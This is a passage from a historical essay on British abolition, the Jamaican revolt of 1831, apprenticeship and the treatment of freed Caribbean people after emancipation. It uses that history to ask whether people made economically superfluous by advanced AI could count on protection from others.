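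Before the election of December 1832, an antislavery journal, *The Tourist*, listed 217 candidates it considered pledged or reliable. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won. Jones cites a similar estimate of 134 in England and Wales, plus perhaps 78 sympathetic members from Scotland and Ireland. The West India interest had at most about twenty members left.

By then the Whigs needed the Saints' supporters more than they had in 1807, because Dissenters had helped put them in power and could punish them at the next election. But nearly five hundred MPs, including Radical and Irish allies, backed the government, so it was in no immediate danger. The theory that insecure rulers make deals with groups like the Saints therefore fits the struggle of 1830 to 1832 better than the period that followed, when the Whigs had a comfortable majority.

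That majority may help explain why ministers moved slowly. In April 1833 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, had to threaten a motion of his own before the government would fix a date for its bill. The same month 339 delegates from local societies met in London and marched to Downing Street the next day. The government's first plan set apprenticeship at twelve years. Buxton proposed one year instead and lost by only seven votes. The minister in charge, Edward Stanley, then cut the term to seven years.

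Slave owners also improved their terms, turning a proposed £15 million loan into the £20 million grant. Buxton reportedly complained that "people's principles are the greatest nuisances in life" as he tried to get reluctant delegates to accept compensation.

The pledged members were far short of a majority, so pledges cannot account for every vote. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, finds that many unpledged members also came to support abolition when they represented places where residents owned slaves in rebellious colonies. He thinks owners there wanted compensation because revolts were lowering the value of their property. Pressure from antislavery voters better explains why the government took up emancipation than why the whole majority supported it.

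The public had a clearer success five years later. In March 1838, a motion to end apprenticeship immediately failed, but 215 of the 484 members voting supported it, although the leaders of both parties opposed it. Campaigners responded with more petitions and meetings, and the government gave in.

### Votes, boycotts, disorder and labor

Of the four kinds of power the protectors might have used, the evidence is best for votes, but mostly from 1830 onwards. Slavery was often absent from eighteenth-century election campaigns. ECPPEC's *Slavery, Abolition & Black Voters*, part of a research project on those elections, notes that early candidates who spoke against abolition are easier to find than those who spoke for it.

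After 1832 the parties were usually so close that Dissenters could decide which one governed. Between 1835 and 1857 the gap in their national vote ranged from 4 to 16 percent, less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. In 1841 the Whigs proposed to end the preference for colonial sugar over slave-grown sugar. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took the abolitionists' side, 33 Whig members deserted their party, and the government fell. This is the best example of the bargaining position that Kaufmann and Pape describe, because antislavery voters could support the Conservatives instead.

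The consumer boycott came earlier and achieved less through economic pressure. After the Commons rejected abolition in April 1791, a pamphlet by William Fox urged Britons to give up West Indian sugar and rum so that they would no longer share in the guilt of slavery. Its printer produced 70,000 copies by the end of the year. Thomas Clarkson, the movement's main travelling organiser, estimated that 300,000 people in England and Wales, roughly one in thirty, stopped using West Indian sugar. He hoped the government would abolish the slave trade to recover its income from sugar duties. Campaigners believed this income fell by £200,000 in the first three months.

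The fall did not last, and the boycott's own effect is hard to isolate because sugar was already scarce and expensive. Some members of the London committee went back to sugar a few years later. Jones argues that the boycott mattered more for recruiting people. Women, who could not sign the petitions of 1792, often led it in their households, and children took part too. Clarkson used Fox's pamphlet to prepare towns for the petition campaign, and organisers in Scotland found that it won over former opponents. On this evidence, the boycott added to political pressure but did too little commercial damage to force a decision.

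Fear of disorder hurt abolition in the 1790s and helped it in the early 1830s. During the French Revolution, conservatives suspected anyone who stirred up the public. In 1830, after a depression and poor harvests, farm laborers rioted across southern England. More riots followed in October 1831, when the Lords blocked a bill to reform Parliament, and by the spring of 1832 many people feared revolution. This pressure helped pass the Reform Act, which gave Dissenters votes they used against slavery.

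But the crowds wanted parliamentary reform and were not threatening to riot for people in the Caribbean. Early in 1832 the Quaker campaigners James Cropper and Joseph Sturge advised the Anti-Slavery Society to do nothing that might harm the reform bill. Opponents of abolition could be violent too. During the Bristol election of 1830, a rival's supporters stormed the antislavery candidate's committee rooms, and fourteen people died.

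Labor is the most important kind of power for the leverage argument, and it has the least evidence here. Kaufmann and Pape's account of these decisions includes no strike in Britain on behalf of the enslaved. Smaller strikes may have taken place, but one large enough to move Parliament would be hard to overlook. A grocer named Wright, of Haverhill in Suffolk, did withdraw his services, advertising in 1792 that his conscience would not let him sell sugar until he could get it from a purer source.

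Some workers threatened to act against abolition. *The Breakthrough 1787–92*, a history of the early campaign, cites a letter in which the mayor of Liverpool reported that carpenters had discussed pulling down abolitionists' houses if Parliament ended the slave trade. Many working-class radicals also resented the movement in the 1820s and 1830s, accusing its middle-class leaders of caring more about slaves abroad than about exploited workers at home.

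The protectors' jobs and businesses did matter indirectly. About three quarters of nonconformists were middle class or artisans, compared with about a third of the population, and growing towns and trade had made these groups larger and richer. They could pay for lecturers and pamphlets, and after 1832 many of them could vote. Whig leaders wanted to satisfy the middle class to isolate more extreme radicals. People whose work and businesses nobody needed would have found it much harder to gain that wealth and political influence.

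Yet economic usefulness did not earn people a vote by itself. Britain's farms, mines and factories depended on laborers, but the Reform Act left most of them without a vote, along with all women. A man qualified by owning or renting enough property. The antislavery public did not have to stop work to be heard in 1833, because enough of its members had already gained the vote through their economic position. The British case cannot show how long those votes would have kept their influence if the economy had stopped needing the voters, because that never happened.

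## The bargaining power the enslaved had themselves

People enslaved in the British Caribbean had no vote and almost no lawful way to protest. But sugar plantations could not run without their work, and in Jamaica they outnumbered whites ten to one. At the end of 1831, more than 20,000 Jamaicans refused to work or took up arms. Parliament voted to end slavery less than two years later. The first premise of the argument from abolition, that the enslaved lacked leverage over the British state, therefore needs qualifying, although historians disagree about how much.

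### What enslaved people could refuse

In May 1833, the minister Edward Stanley introduced the government's plan for emancipation and described how the law worked in Jamaica (Hansard, *Ministerial Proposition for the Emancipation of Slaves*). A man who thought his flogging unjust had to complain to two magistrates who owned slaves themselves. If they did not believe him, he received a second flogging for complaining. According to *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (Reckord, 1968), slaveholders permitted no organised activity except religious meetings.

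Owners could force people into the fields more easily than they could make them work hard. In the colony of Demerara, now part of Guyana, the British government had restricted flogging and appointed an official to keep count of it. Owners reported 17,359 punishments there in 1829 and 21,656 in 1831, even though the enslaved population had fallen from about 61,600 to 58,000. Lord Howick, until recently a junior colonial minister, told the Commons that three quarters of the punishments were for bad work, and that punishment was having less and less effect.

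Refusing together was more dangerous. A few months before the debate, everyone enslaved on one estate in Antigua stopped work and would not let the manager punish the first person to refuse. The manager fetched two companies of infantry, lined them up in front of the workers' houses with loaded muskets, and had the leaders punished. Howick told this story to show that slavery depended "from hour to hour" on British troops. By refusing together, the enslaved could make Britain send soldiers more often, even though they could not stop it from sending them.

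Enslaved people also became harder to replace after 1807, when owners could no longer buy people from Africa. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022) uses the island's slave registers to show that survival improved considerably among infants and young children, who would not become productive workers for years. Owners had begun to invest in future workers because they could no longer buy new ones. The effect was much weaker in Demerara. Its sugar estates held 47,456 people in 1829, and deaths there exceeded births by 2,745 over the next three years. Howick blamed managers who worked for absent owners and competed to produce the largest crop at the lowest cost.

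The British state needed this labor less than the planters did. Stanley said the West Indian question affected £5 million of revenue. He presumably meant a yearly sum, which would be about a tenth of the Treasury's tax income. But most of that £5 million came from duties on goods that Britons wanted to buy, and Britain could have taxed sugar from other countries instead.

### The Jamaican revolt

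Sam Sharpe, an enslaved domestic servant in Montego Bay and a Baptist deacon, planned the Jamaican rising as a strike. He could read, followed the antislavery campaign in Britain, and had concluded from the Bible that the enslaved had a right to freedom. He later told a missionary that the enslaved were to refuse to work after the Christmas holidays, when the cane harvest was due to begin, until their masters acknowledged their freedom and agreed to pay wages. He expected the whites to shoot hostages, but the strikers were not to fight back.

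Sharpe's helpers spread the plan through prayer meetings. After a meeting, they asked a chosen few to stay behind and tried to persuade them to swear on the Bible not to work after Christmas. Some other leaders took military titles and commanded an armed regiment, and they claimed that Sharpe had planned an armed rebellion too. Reckord suggests that most people may have been meant to strike while a smaller group fought in support.

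The revolt began with a fire on the Kensington estate on 27 December 1831 and spread across Jamaica's western parishes. Gott (2020), in *Slave rebellions in the Caribbean hasten the end of slavery*, quotes a man who told a missionary, "We have worked enough already". Gott writes that over 20,000 people took part, while The Gazette's *This month in history* puts the number at up to 60,000, a fifth of the island's enslaved population. The rebels damaged about a tenth of Jamaica's sugar estates. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* counts 207 damaged properties in five western parishes and 19 elsewhere.

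The militia and the army put down the revolt within weeks. Fourteen planters died. Estimates of deaths among the enslaved range from about 500 (Ward) to over a thousand (Zoellner, *Island on Fire*). Most accounts agree on 300 or more executions, so the estimates differ mainly in how many people soldiers and militiamen killed without trial. Even at the lowest estimate, about 35 enslaved people died for every planter. The courts offered the survivors little protection. Two of the three magistrates who tried Sharpe were slaveholders and the third was a leading planter's son, according to the University of Southampton, which has published the trial record. The authorities hanged Sharpe on 23 May 1832.

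Events in Britain had helped start the revolt. In April 1831 abolitionists in the Commons launched a campaign for immediate emancipation. Jamaican planters responded with months of public meetings, where speakers advocated armed resistance and discussed getting help from the United States. The enslaved heard about this, and a rumor spread that the king was about to free them and that their masters meant to prevent it. The government in London expected trouble and in June sent the colonies a royal proclamation to calm people, but Jamaica's governor did not publish it until December.

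Ward concludes that the revolt began where Baptist missionaries had given enslaved congregational leaders the most independence. Some historians have attributed it to worsening conditions on the estates, and drought and disease did make 1831 a hard year. But Ward finds no general decline in treatment before the revolt, and running away was usually less common than average on the estates that later rebelled. If he is right, the enslaved people's most effective use of their own power depended partly on their protectors, whose campaign gave them hope and whose chapels gave them a way to organise.

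### How the revolt reached British politics

Ministers first treated the revolt as a misfortune for the planters. In the March 1832 debate recorded in Hansard as *Sugar Duties*, the government proposed temporary financial relief for the colonies and cited the damage in Jamaica as one reason. It attached none of the conditions it had set for more permanent help.

Jamaican whites then badly damaged their own cause by blaming the missionaries for the revolt and forming mobs that destroyed fourteen chapels. Hansard's *Slavery in the Colonies* records Buxton's description of these attacks to the Commons in May 1832. He said that several magistrates had watched the destruction, and he read out colonial newspapers that recommended flogging or hanging missionaries. He added that he would let the religious persecution continue if he did not hate it so much, because it was bound to turn the whole English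 public against the colonists.

Buxton had good reason to expect this. The missionaries were mostly Baptists and Methodists, like many of the campaign's supporters in Britain. Those supporters might see a Baptist whose chapel a mob had burned as someone like themselves, and a whipped field worker as a distant stranger.

A week after Sharpe's execution, Parliament appointed a committee to consider how to abolish slavery, and dozens of witnesses testified. In the 1833 debates, Howick quoted the confession of an enslaved gardener, one of the revolt's leaders, who said that nobody had ever flogged him or his fellow leader. Howick took this to mean that milder treatment would not prevent revolts, because the ablest enslaved people objected more to working without pay than to being flogged.

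### Whether revolt ended slavery

Ward holds that Parliament abolished slavery because of the revolt and to prevent another. In his journal article, he calls the revolt "the immediate cause" of the vote. Speeches from 1833 give this view some support. Hansard reports that Buxton told the Commons in June that Jamaica was on the eve of an insurrection, and that members had to decide whether freedom would come by law or in some other way. Stanley argued that Parliament could neither go back nor stand still, since news of its debates would reach the enslaved whatever it did. Leon-Ablan finds that unpledged members tended to support abolition when their constituents owned slaves in rebellious colonies. This finding also supports Ward's view, and it is better evidence than the speeches because abolitionists had reason to exaggerate the danger.

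There are also reasons to doubt that the revolt made Parliament act. Ward's registers can show why the revolt broke out, but not why Parliament voted as it did. The rebels lost, and slavery in Jamaica had already survived a century of outbreaks, one every five years on average. Stanley described the government as under pressure from two conflicting parties, the owners with money at stake and a British public that no minister could ignore. He spoke of the colonies' people as depending on Britain for protection. He may not have wanted to admit that rebels had forced the government to act, but his account fits what is known about the election of 1832.

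Zoellner thinks the revolt failed militarily but worked because the rebels' suffering galvanized public opinion in Britain. The burned chapels make this plausible. However, the public campaign was already enormous before the revolt, with slightly more petitions in 1830–31 than in 1833. The revolt therefore did not create the movement, though it may have made existing supporters more determined or changed how they voted.

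Earlier revolts had more mixed effects. In 1791 enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. They eventually defeated Napoleon's attempt to re-enslave them and founded Haiti in 1804, which is the clearest proof that enslaved people could free themselves by force. They also had leverage because France needed them as soldiers. As the Conservative Robert Peel reminded the Commons in 1832, the French revolutionary government abolished slavery in 1794 to persuade them to help fight off the British.

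But in Britain the same revolt helped to stop reform. Blackburn writes that it and the fear of French radicalism together ended all hope of abolition for a time, and led Wilberforce to stop pressing the issue in Parliament. The effect later weakened, because renewed war with France made Haiti in practice Britain's ally. Revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 helped the movement more, by turning abolitionists' attention from the slave trade to slavery itself. After the Demerara revolt, a court sentenced a missionary named Smith to death, partly because he had written in his private journal that slavery's evils could not be mitigated and that the system must be abolished. Buxton was still using the case against the planters nine years later.

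Peel and Buxton drew opposite lessons from the revolt in Jamaica. Peel said that it showed the danger of raising false hopes, and that the government would have to put down any further rising by force. Buxton asked whether the British people would pay for a war in which their own sympathies "would lean toward the enemy". A year later, Howick similarly asked whether British troops should be "slaughtering men" for resisting forced labor.

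Buxton's question suggests how public opinion and the danger of revolt worked together. Britain had enough soldiers to hold Jamaica, but a government that used them repeatedly would have had to answer to antislavery voters. Parliament had little to fear from such voters when revolt frightened it in the 1790s, but by 1832 many members were about to face them. This explains the different effects of the two revolts better than fear of violence alone, though the French Revolution makes the comparison imperfect. The revolt of 1831 was also not an entirely independent cause of emancipation, since the British campaign had helped to set it off.

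### The promise of free labor

The enslaved drew a second source of power from what people expected them to do after emancipation. Members of Parliament wanted to know whether anyone would still grow sugar, and supporters of emancipation tried to reassure them. In June 1833, according to The Spectator, Buxton maintained "very earnestly" that free labor was cheaper than slave labor, and pointed to the good conduct of freed people in Trinidad. Three days earlier, according to Hansard, an opponent had told the Commons that the free-labor settlement there had totally failed.

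Stanley had offered more evidence in May. In Antigua, the authorities had freed 371 Africans taken from slave ships and 36 other people. Only six of the Africans had since needed public support, all because of age or infirmity. Stanley had also met the president of Venezuela, which had been freeing enslaved people gradually since 1821. The president told him that free laborers worked with more energy than the slaves beside them and that farming was flourishing.

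Neither example shows much about sugar plantations. The Africans in Antigua did much of the heavy work in St. John's, but that is weak evidence that they would have chosen to cut cane. Venezuela was recovering from its war against Spain, so peace could explain its growth just as well as free labor could.

Stanley seems to have had doubts. He argued that a fall in sugar production might even help the planters, since the colonies were sending Britain a million hundredweight a year more than it could use. He also worried that where land was plentiful, freed people would grow their own food and stop working for planters. His answer was apprenticeship, which reserved three quarters of their working time for their former owners. King's Collections, an online archive of King's College London, says the government wanted both to avoid conflict and to keep the plantations supplied with workers.

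Howick supported freedom even if it meant the end of sugar growing. He wanted complete emancipation on a fixed date and opposed compulsory work. He admitted that sugar growing would probably end if the colonists refused to cooperate, because the freed people could live better than before by working on their own land for thirty or forty days a year. He thought its end would be a real loss to both Britain and the freed people, but he preferred that to forcing them to work.

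Even Howick, though, did not propose that Britain support people who could not support themselves. Enslaved Jamaicans already grew most of their own food on plots the estates gave them. By his account, the only food a planter usually supplied was a third of a barrel of herrings per person each year. He could accept that freed people might be useless to British commerce because he expected them to need nothing from the British taxpayer.

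Moral arguments came first in these speeches, and Stanley praised Britain for putting justice and religion ahead of trade. But he also called emancipation a "mighty experiment", and one result he hoped for was that the freed people would keep working. That prospect made emancipation look cheaper and safer, which probably won over some members whom moral arguments alone would not have moved. Nobody can say how many, because Parliament never voted on whether to free people it expected to be both idle and dependent.

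Planters still needed workers after emancipation, which also gave freed people some say over the terms of their work. The philosopher Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a series of experiments, and argues that freed people's disputes over those terms helped to shape what others understood freedom to mean.

### What superfluous people would lack

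Economically superfluous people could not use Sharpe's plan. He timed the strike for the harvest, when a refusal to work would cost the planters most, but people whom nobody wants to employ could not put pressure on anyone by striking or working slowly. No employer would have a reason to keep their children healthy as future workers, as Jamaican owners did once they could no longer buy replacements. Their protectors could not reassure a doubtful legislature that these people would soon support themselves by working. Most would also lack enough land to feed themselves, the fallback that Howick expected freed Jamaicans to have.

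People could still revolt by attacking data centers and power lines, much as the Jamaican rebels burned sugar estates, but automated police and armies would make a revolt easier to defeat. The owners of advanced AI would also lack the slaveholders' financial reason to limit the killing, which was that every rebel who died was a worker lost. Superfluous people might still gain sympathy if a government attacked them, as the Jamaican rebels and missionaries gained it, but they would then be relying on other people's bargaining power.

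## How freed people were treated while their labor was still wanted

Emancipation gave enslaved people in the British Caribbean legal freedom in two stages, but no land or money and very little political power. The £20 million went to their former owners. Many freed people expected at least to keep their cottages and their provision grounds, the plots where they had long grown their own food. According to *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015), the planter-dominated courts soon ruled against this. The argument from abolition assumes that the protection was real, but that depends on whether one looks at legal status, income, land or votes.

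### Apprenticeship

On 1 August 1834 most enslaved people over the age of six became apprentices. Antigua's legislature instead freed everyone at once, which King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* calls a success. Elsewhere, the Act published in the Irish Statute Book let former owners demand up to 45 hours of work a week from field workers until August 1840. Domestic workers were to go free two years earlier. *There Is in the Great Big Law Too Much Bad Little Law* (Cazzola, 2024) reports that apprentices received food, clothing and shelter for these hours, and wages only for extra work. It adds that they needed their former owner's permission to move to another colony, and that in some colonies owners could still sell them or hire them out.

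Parliament left many details to colonial assemblies, which planters dominated. For example, it did not specify how to spread the 45 hours over the week. Jamaican apprentices wanted nine-hour days, to have half of Friday and half of Saturday for their own crops. Planters wanted eight-hour days, which left apprentices little time to reach plots that could be miles away.

Owners could no longer legally flog anyone themselves. Parliament gave that power to special magistrates, over a hundred across the colonies, about 60 of them in Jamaica. They could order fines, floggings, hard labor or time on the workhouse treadmill. The law exempted women from flogging, but workhouse staff whipped women on the treadmill too. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) reports that magistrates relied on planters' hospitality as they toured their districts, and that planters often won them over. Some magistrates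 made apprentices repay planters the hours they had lost in the workhouse, which left those planters little reason to hesitate before having a worker punished. Sturge and Harvey's *The West Indies in 1837* condemned this practice as illegal.

Some campaigners had asked for a system like this. In 1833 members of the Anti-Slavery Society promised to "supersede the private cart-whip, and replace it with the magisterial tread-mill". They objected to the master's arbitrary power more than to compulsion itself.

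Apprenticed parents refused to let their children under six work in the fields, because the Act had freed those children. Apprentices also took their employers to the magistrates over beatings and withheld allowances, and in extreme cases a magistrate could release an apprentice entirely. But most magistrates favored the planters. One apprentice told John Colthurst, a magistrate in Barbados and St Vincent, that people were grateful to the king for freeing them but found "too much bad little law" inside the big law.

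In 1837 the Quaker campaigner Joseph Sturge went to the Caribbean to collect evidence. He paid for the freedom of James Williams, an eighteen-year-old Jamaican apprentice, and took him to Britain. In *A Narrative of Events Since the First of August, 1834*, Williams reported that apprentices suffered more punishment than they had as slaves, and an official inquiry in Jamaica confirmed his account.

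Huzzey, in *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation*, explains how this ended apprenticeship. Sturge's allies revived the public campaign and seemed likely to win a majority in Parliament. The Colonial Secretary, Lord Glenelg, who also feared a revolt, privately encouraged governors to end apprenticeship locally. The colonial assemblies then abolished it themselves before Parliament could overrule them. Jamaica's planters also resented Parliament for having just taken control of their prisons. On 1 August 1838 about 311,000 Jamaicans became fully free, two years earlier than planned for field workers. Four years after emancipation, the freed people's protectors were still monitoring the planters and could still force them to back down.

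### How planters kept labor cheap

Many freed people at first stayed away from work. Three weeks after full freedom, Richard Lewis, who managed the Ballards Valley estate in Jamaica, wrote that people on nine tenths of the estates were refusing to return. Jamaican workers considered 1s 6d a day (one and a half shillings, at twenty shillings to the pound) a fair minimum because they had earned that for extra hours as apprentices. Planters in each parish agreed among themselves what wage to offer. The table combines Griffith-Hughes's figures for Jamaica with those of Thierens (2009) for other colonies.

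| Place | Pay soon after August 1838 |
|---|---|
| Most Jamaican parishes | 1s a day |
| St Mary and St Dorothy, Jamaica | 1s 6d a day |
| St James, Jamaica | 7½d a day, with two days' labor owed for house and ground |
| British Guiana and Trinidad | 1s 6d to 2s 1d a task, with up to three tasks on some days |
| Barbados, Antigua and St Kitts | as low as 1s a day or less |

Planters then took back part of the wage as rent. Some charged every member of a household over twelve. In Jamaica rent could reach almost half of ordinary pay, and tenants who worked elsewhere usually paid more than those who worked for their landlord. Someone who asked for higher pay could therefore lose a job, a house and a crop at the same time. The governor reported that planters had forced hundreds of people from their homes, and in 1839 the assembly passed new laws on ejectment and trespass that strengthened the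 planters' position.

Other laws made it hard to live without an employer. Colonial legislatures copied English statutes that treated people with no visible livelihood as vagrants. A worker who broke a labor contract could go to prison, while an employer who mistreated a worker risked only a fine. In Spanish Town, Jamaica, magistrates convicted more than 130 laborers in two months of 1839 for disorderly conduct, breach of contract or petty theft. Britain treated its own poor much the same way in this respect. Cazzola points out that British courts prosecuted thousands of workers every year under similar laws.

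Colonial governments also kept land out of reach. The Crown owned 83 percent of Trinidad and sold none of it until Indian workers had arrived in large numbers. Elsewhere, governments set high prices for Crown land or sold it only in large lots. Jamaica taxed the goods that laborers bought, and in the 1840s its assembly planned a further tax for road repairs. The Colonial Secretary was Lord Stanley, who had presented the emancipation plan to the Commons in 1833. He objected that the new tax would push people into wage labor by "producing artificial poverty".

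Planters also looked abroad for workers who would be bound by contract. Jamaica received 261 people from India in 1845, 1,890 in 1846 and 2,400 in 1847, who were offered a shilling a day and free housing. The manager who had taken over at Ballards Valley was pleased to have them "located on the Estate and always at command". When their five-year contracts ended, Jamaica could not afford the passages home that it owed them. By Griffith-Hughes's figures, 1,463 people accepted a bonus instead, 1,570 eventually returned to India, and officials recorded 269 deaths. About 1,250 people, more than a quarter of those who came, were unaccounted for, and the official in charge of immigration presumed that most of them had died. The scheme brought fewer than 5,000 Indians to Jamaica, too few to replace 311,000 freed people, so it probably lowered wages there less than rents and evictions did.

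Dippel and colleagues find that wages across 14 British sugar colonies stayed high until 1845 but had fallen back to their level before full freedom by 1848. They attribute this to planters getting better at using the law to coerce workers. The timing suggests that Parliament also contributed when it began removing the preference for colonial sugar in 1846. As sugar prices fell, Jamaican planters cut wages by up to a third, and many stopped paying regularly.

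### Land in Jamaica and Barbados

Jamaicans could escape some of these pressures because their island had idle land. The number of sugar estates fell from 646 in 1834 to 330 in 1854, and police had trouble keeping people off abandoned estates and remote hillsides. Missionaries such as the Baptist William Knibb bought failed estates, divided them into small plots and founded "free villages". About 19,000 freed people had settled in such villages with their families by 1844. An acre usually cost £2 to £3, or 40 to 60 days' pay at a shilling a day, and buyers could pay in installments. According to Country Studies, the number of black freeholders in Jamaica rose from 2,014 in 1838 to more than 50,000 in 1859. Thousands more farmed land without title.

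Some freed people stayed on the estates. At Worthy Park, a large Jamaican plantation that stopped charging its workers rent, about 80 percent of the former apprentice workforce still worked full time in the 1840s, though the number of women had fallen by a quarter. But a family with a few acres could decide how much estate work to do and stay away during the sugar harvest, when its own crops also needed attention.

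Planters owned and cultivated nearly all the land in Barbados. In openDemocracy's *Stealing freedom*, the historian Alana Johnson describes how they used this advantage. Under the Contract Act of 1838, laborers could live on an estate only while they worked there, normally five days a week. Planters often evicted people at night, dismantling their houses and throwing their belongings into the road. One planter evicted Betsy Cleaver for disobedience when she was heavily pregnant and had two young children. She had partly built the house herself. When she took refuge with her infirm, nearly blind uncle, the planter evicted everyone in his house too.

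Over a thousand Barbadians a year left for British Guiana, where employers paid much more. The Barbadian legislature responded by restricting emigration and making it a crime to advise anyone to go. Barbadian planters wanted labor as much as Jamaican planters did, but their workers had no way to live on the island except by working on the plantations, so the demand for their labor gave them little bargaining power.

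Later wages followed the same pattern. The price of sugar fell by three quarters between 1838 and 1913, which should have lowered wages everywhere. Dippel and colleagues estimate that wages fell by about a quarter in colonies that kept growing mainly sugar, but rose by about a fifth in colonies that gave it up, where imprisonment also fell by about half. They attribute the difference to weakened planters no longer being able to keep people off the land. Imprisonment is a rough measure of coercion because the figures include ordinary crime. But soil, climate and hurricanes largely determined which colonies gave up sugar, so the comparison is more convincing than one between places that chose different policies.

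### Whether British protectors kept watching

For about a year after August 1838, the Colonial Office still restrained the planters. It rejected laws from St Vincent on vagrancy, policing and labor contracts because Lord Glenelg, the Colonial Secretary, thought they would revive evils that Parliament had meant to end. But the model laws he sent to the colonies also punished vagrancy, squatting and breach of contract. His undersecretary, James Stephen, tried and failed to keep the special magistrates as a check on local ones. Lord John Russell, who became Colonial Secretary in 1839, sympathized more with the planters and interfered less with their assemblies.

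Public pressure faded as well, though Huzzey argues that Britons remained hostile to slavery. In his account, campaigners no longer had a simple demand that Parliament could satisfy. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society, which Sturge helped to found in 1839, turned mainly to slavery in other countries. From 1842, petitions went to a committee with no power and no longer led to a debate in Parliament. Rents and vagrancy laws were also harder to campaign against than slavery, partly because Britain had similar laws.

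Many campaigners may not have shared freed people's goals. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* argues that mainstream antislavery had adopted the slave owners' ideas that black workers were suited to growing sugar and that even free black workers needed white managers. When a Jamaican left an estate to farm for himself, people who believed this could see it as a sign that emancipation was failing.

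### Morant Bay and the end of Jamaica's assembly

By 1865 many Jamaicans were still earning less than a shilling a day on the plantations, no more than most parishes had offered in 1838. Making Freedom's *Morant Bay Rebellion* also lists as grievances the high rents for provision grounds that people believed were theirs and a general sense of injustice. Early that year Edward Underhill, secretary of the Baptist Missionary Society, wrote to the Colonial Secretary about the island's poverty. His *Tragedy of Morant Bay* later recounted the letter and the violence that followed.

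Tensions over land turned violent in October 1865, after a court in Morant Bay tried a villager for grazing an animal on an abandoned estate. Paul Bogle, a Baptist deacon like Sam Sharpe, led a crowd to the courthouse. The National Archives' *The Morant Bay Rebellion, October 1865* recounts that the militia opened fire, and the crowd attacked them and burned the building. Eighteen militiamen and at least seven rioters died.

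The governor, Edward Eyre, declared martial law. According to a report reproduced by The Victorian Web, a royal commission later found that the authorities had put 439 people to death, burned 1,000 homes and flogged at least 600 people, many of them women. The National Archives puts the death toll at 469. The dead included George William Gordon, a politician born into slavery who had become one of Eyre's leading critics. Soldiers hanged him after a hasty trial.

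The government in London recalled Eyre, and the killings split British opinion, as Huzzey describes in *Jamaica's Morant Bay Rebellion*. The philosopher John Stuart Mill led a campaign to have Eyre tried for murder, while the writer Thomas Carlyle led one in his defense. No court convicted him. A flogged Jamaican could not win damages either, because Jamaica's legislature had passed a law protecting officials from such claims. British protectors could still force an inquiry and get a governor removed, but only after hundreds of people had died.

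In 1866 Jamaica's assembly voted to abolish itself, and the island became a Crown colony, governed without an elected legislature. Planters had long used the assembly against freed people, but freed people's influence in it had been growing. A man could vote if he owned property worth £6, which brought some of the new freeholders into the electorate. By the middle of the century, according to Dippel and colleagues, the planters' party had lost its majority and as many as 38 percent of legislators were black. The assembly then made voting harder, and from 1859 it charged voters ten shillings, which was ten days' pay for many laborers. Cazzola treats the abolition of the assembly as the last step in keeping black Jamaicans from taking control of it.

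Parliament gave many urban working men in Britain the vote in 1867, and in 1875 it stopped treating a worker's breach of contract as a crime. Caribbean workers had lived under similar labor laws, but most of their colonies lost their elected assemblies in these years, and their labor laws did not improve in a comparable way. Racism also helps explain the difference, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the vote. Still, British workers won this protection after they gained political power of their own, while people in Jamaica who depended on the sympathy of others did not get it.

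### What freed people gained, and how

Freedom still brought large gains. After 1838 nobody could legally sell a person or break up a family by selling its members. Women could leave field work, and many did. Families could own land and pass it on. In Martha Brae, a free village, some plots became "family land", where every descendant of the first buyer kept the right to build a house, grow food and come back to live. Missionaries opened schools, but far too few. Griffith-Hughes's figures for 1840 include 99 mission teachers in Jamaica (76 of them Baptist), or about one for every 3,100 freed people.

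The evidence on health is thinner. The website Smoke Tree Manor gives Jamaica's population as 371,070 in 1834 and 506,154 in 1871, even though epidemics killed almost 60,000 people in between. Immigration was far too small to account for that growth, so births must have far exceeded deaths. On Demerara's sugar estates just before emancipation, deaths had exceeded births. The two colonies differed in other ways, but Dippel and colleagues also find that death rates after emancipation were higher in parishes with more sugar cane. Leaving the cane fields may well have helped people live longer.

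British protectors ended slavery and apprenticeship, then largely lost interest, doing little after 1838 about wages, rents or land. Freedom allowed people to make most of the later improvements in their lives themselves, with help from missionaries. An essay in History in Focus questions the usual emphasis on dominant planters and weak freed people. The growth of freeholding supports that criticism for Jamaica, though not for Barbados.

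Freed people could improve their lives because others still wanted their work. Thierens writes that people in British Guiana and Trinidad saved their high wages to buy land, and that Jamaicans could buy an acre with a couple of months' wages. Freed people could hold out for better terms because a planter without workers would lose his crop. Barbadians who could not get land at home went to a colony where employers were short of labor.

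In the colonies that gave up sugar, freed people could do well after the estates closed because they had land and buyers for their crops. Smallholders and squatters produced 10 percent of Jamaica's exports in 1850 and 39 percent in 1890. The falling demand for plantation labor did them little harm while their own farming was still profitable.

Under advanced AI, people could not count on income from either wages or land. Employers would not pay them enough to save for land, and machines would undersell most of what they produced on it. In *Happy endings?*, O'Connell Davidson (2014) points out that for many people released from slavery, legal freedom meant little more than the chance to starve or be punished for trying not to. She describes a belief that later grew out of struggles over race, class and gender, that people are fully free only if a welfare system protects them whatever their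 labor is worth on the market.

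## Ending exploitation versus supporting people whose labor is unwanted

Caribbean slave owners harmed people in order to get work out of them. In Jamaica in the 1820s, enslaved people sold for an average of just under £45, according to Griffith-Hughes, and owners paid that much because they expected to earn it back from sugar. The labor of economically superfluous people would not be worth buying, so nobody would gain by working them to exhaustion, and the main danger to them would be neglect.

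Exploited people and people whose labor is unwanted need different remedies. Britain could protect enslaved people by stopping their owners from exploiting them, partly by denying owners the courts and soldiers they relied on to hold people. When Parliament lost interest after 1838, freed people were poor and badly governed, but they were still free and many could feed themselves. Superfluous people would need upkeep, the continuing provision of income, goods and services, and would have nothing to live on if a legislature lost interest in them. Parliament could end slavery with one Act and a few years of supervision, but legislatures would have to fund upkeep in every budget for as long as people needed it.

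The lack of profit would help superfluous people in one respect, because no one would lobby to prolong their suffering the way planters lobbied to keep slavery. The history of child protection in the United States suggests that this can make a large difference. Campaigners founded the first child protection society in New York in 1874 and won laws against cruelty to children within a few years. Employers profited from child labor, however, and serious federal limits on it came only in the 1930s.

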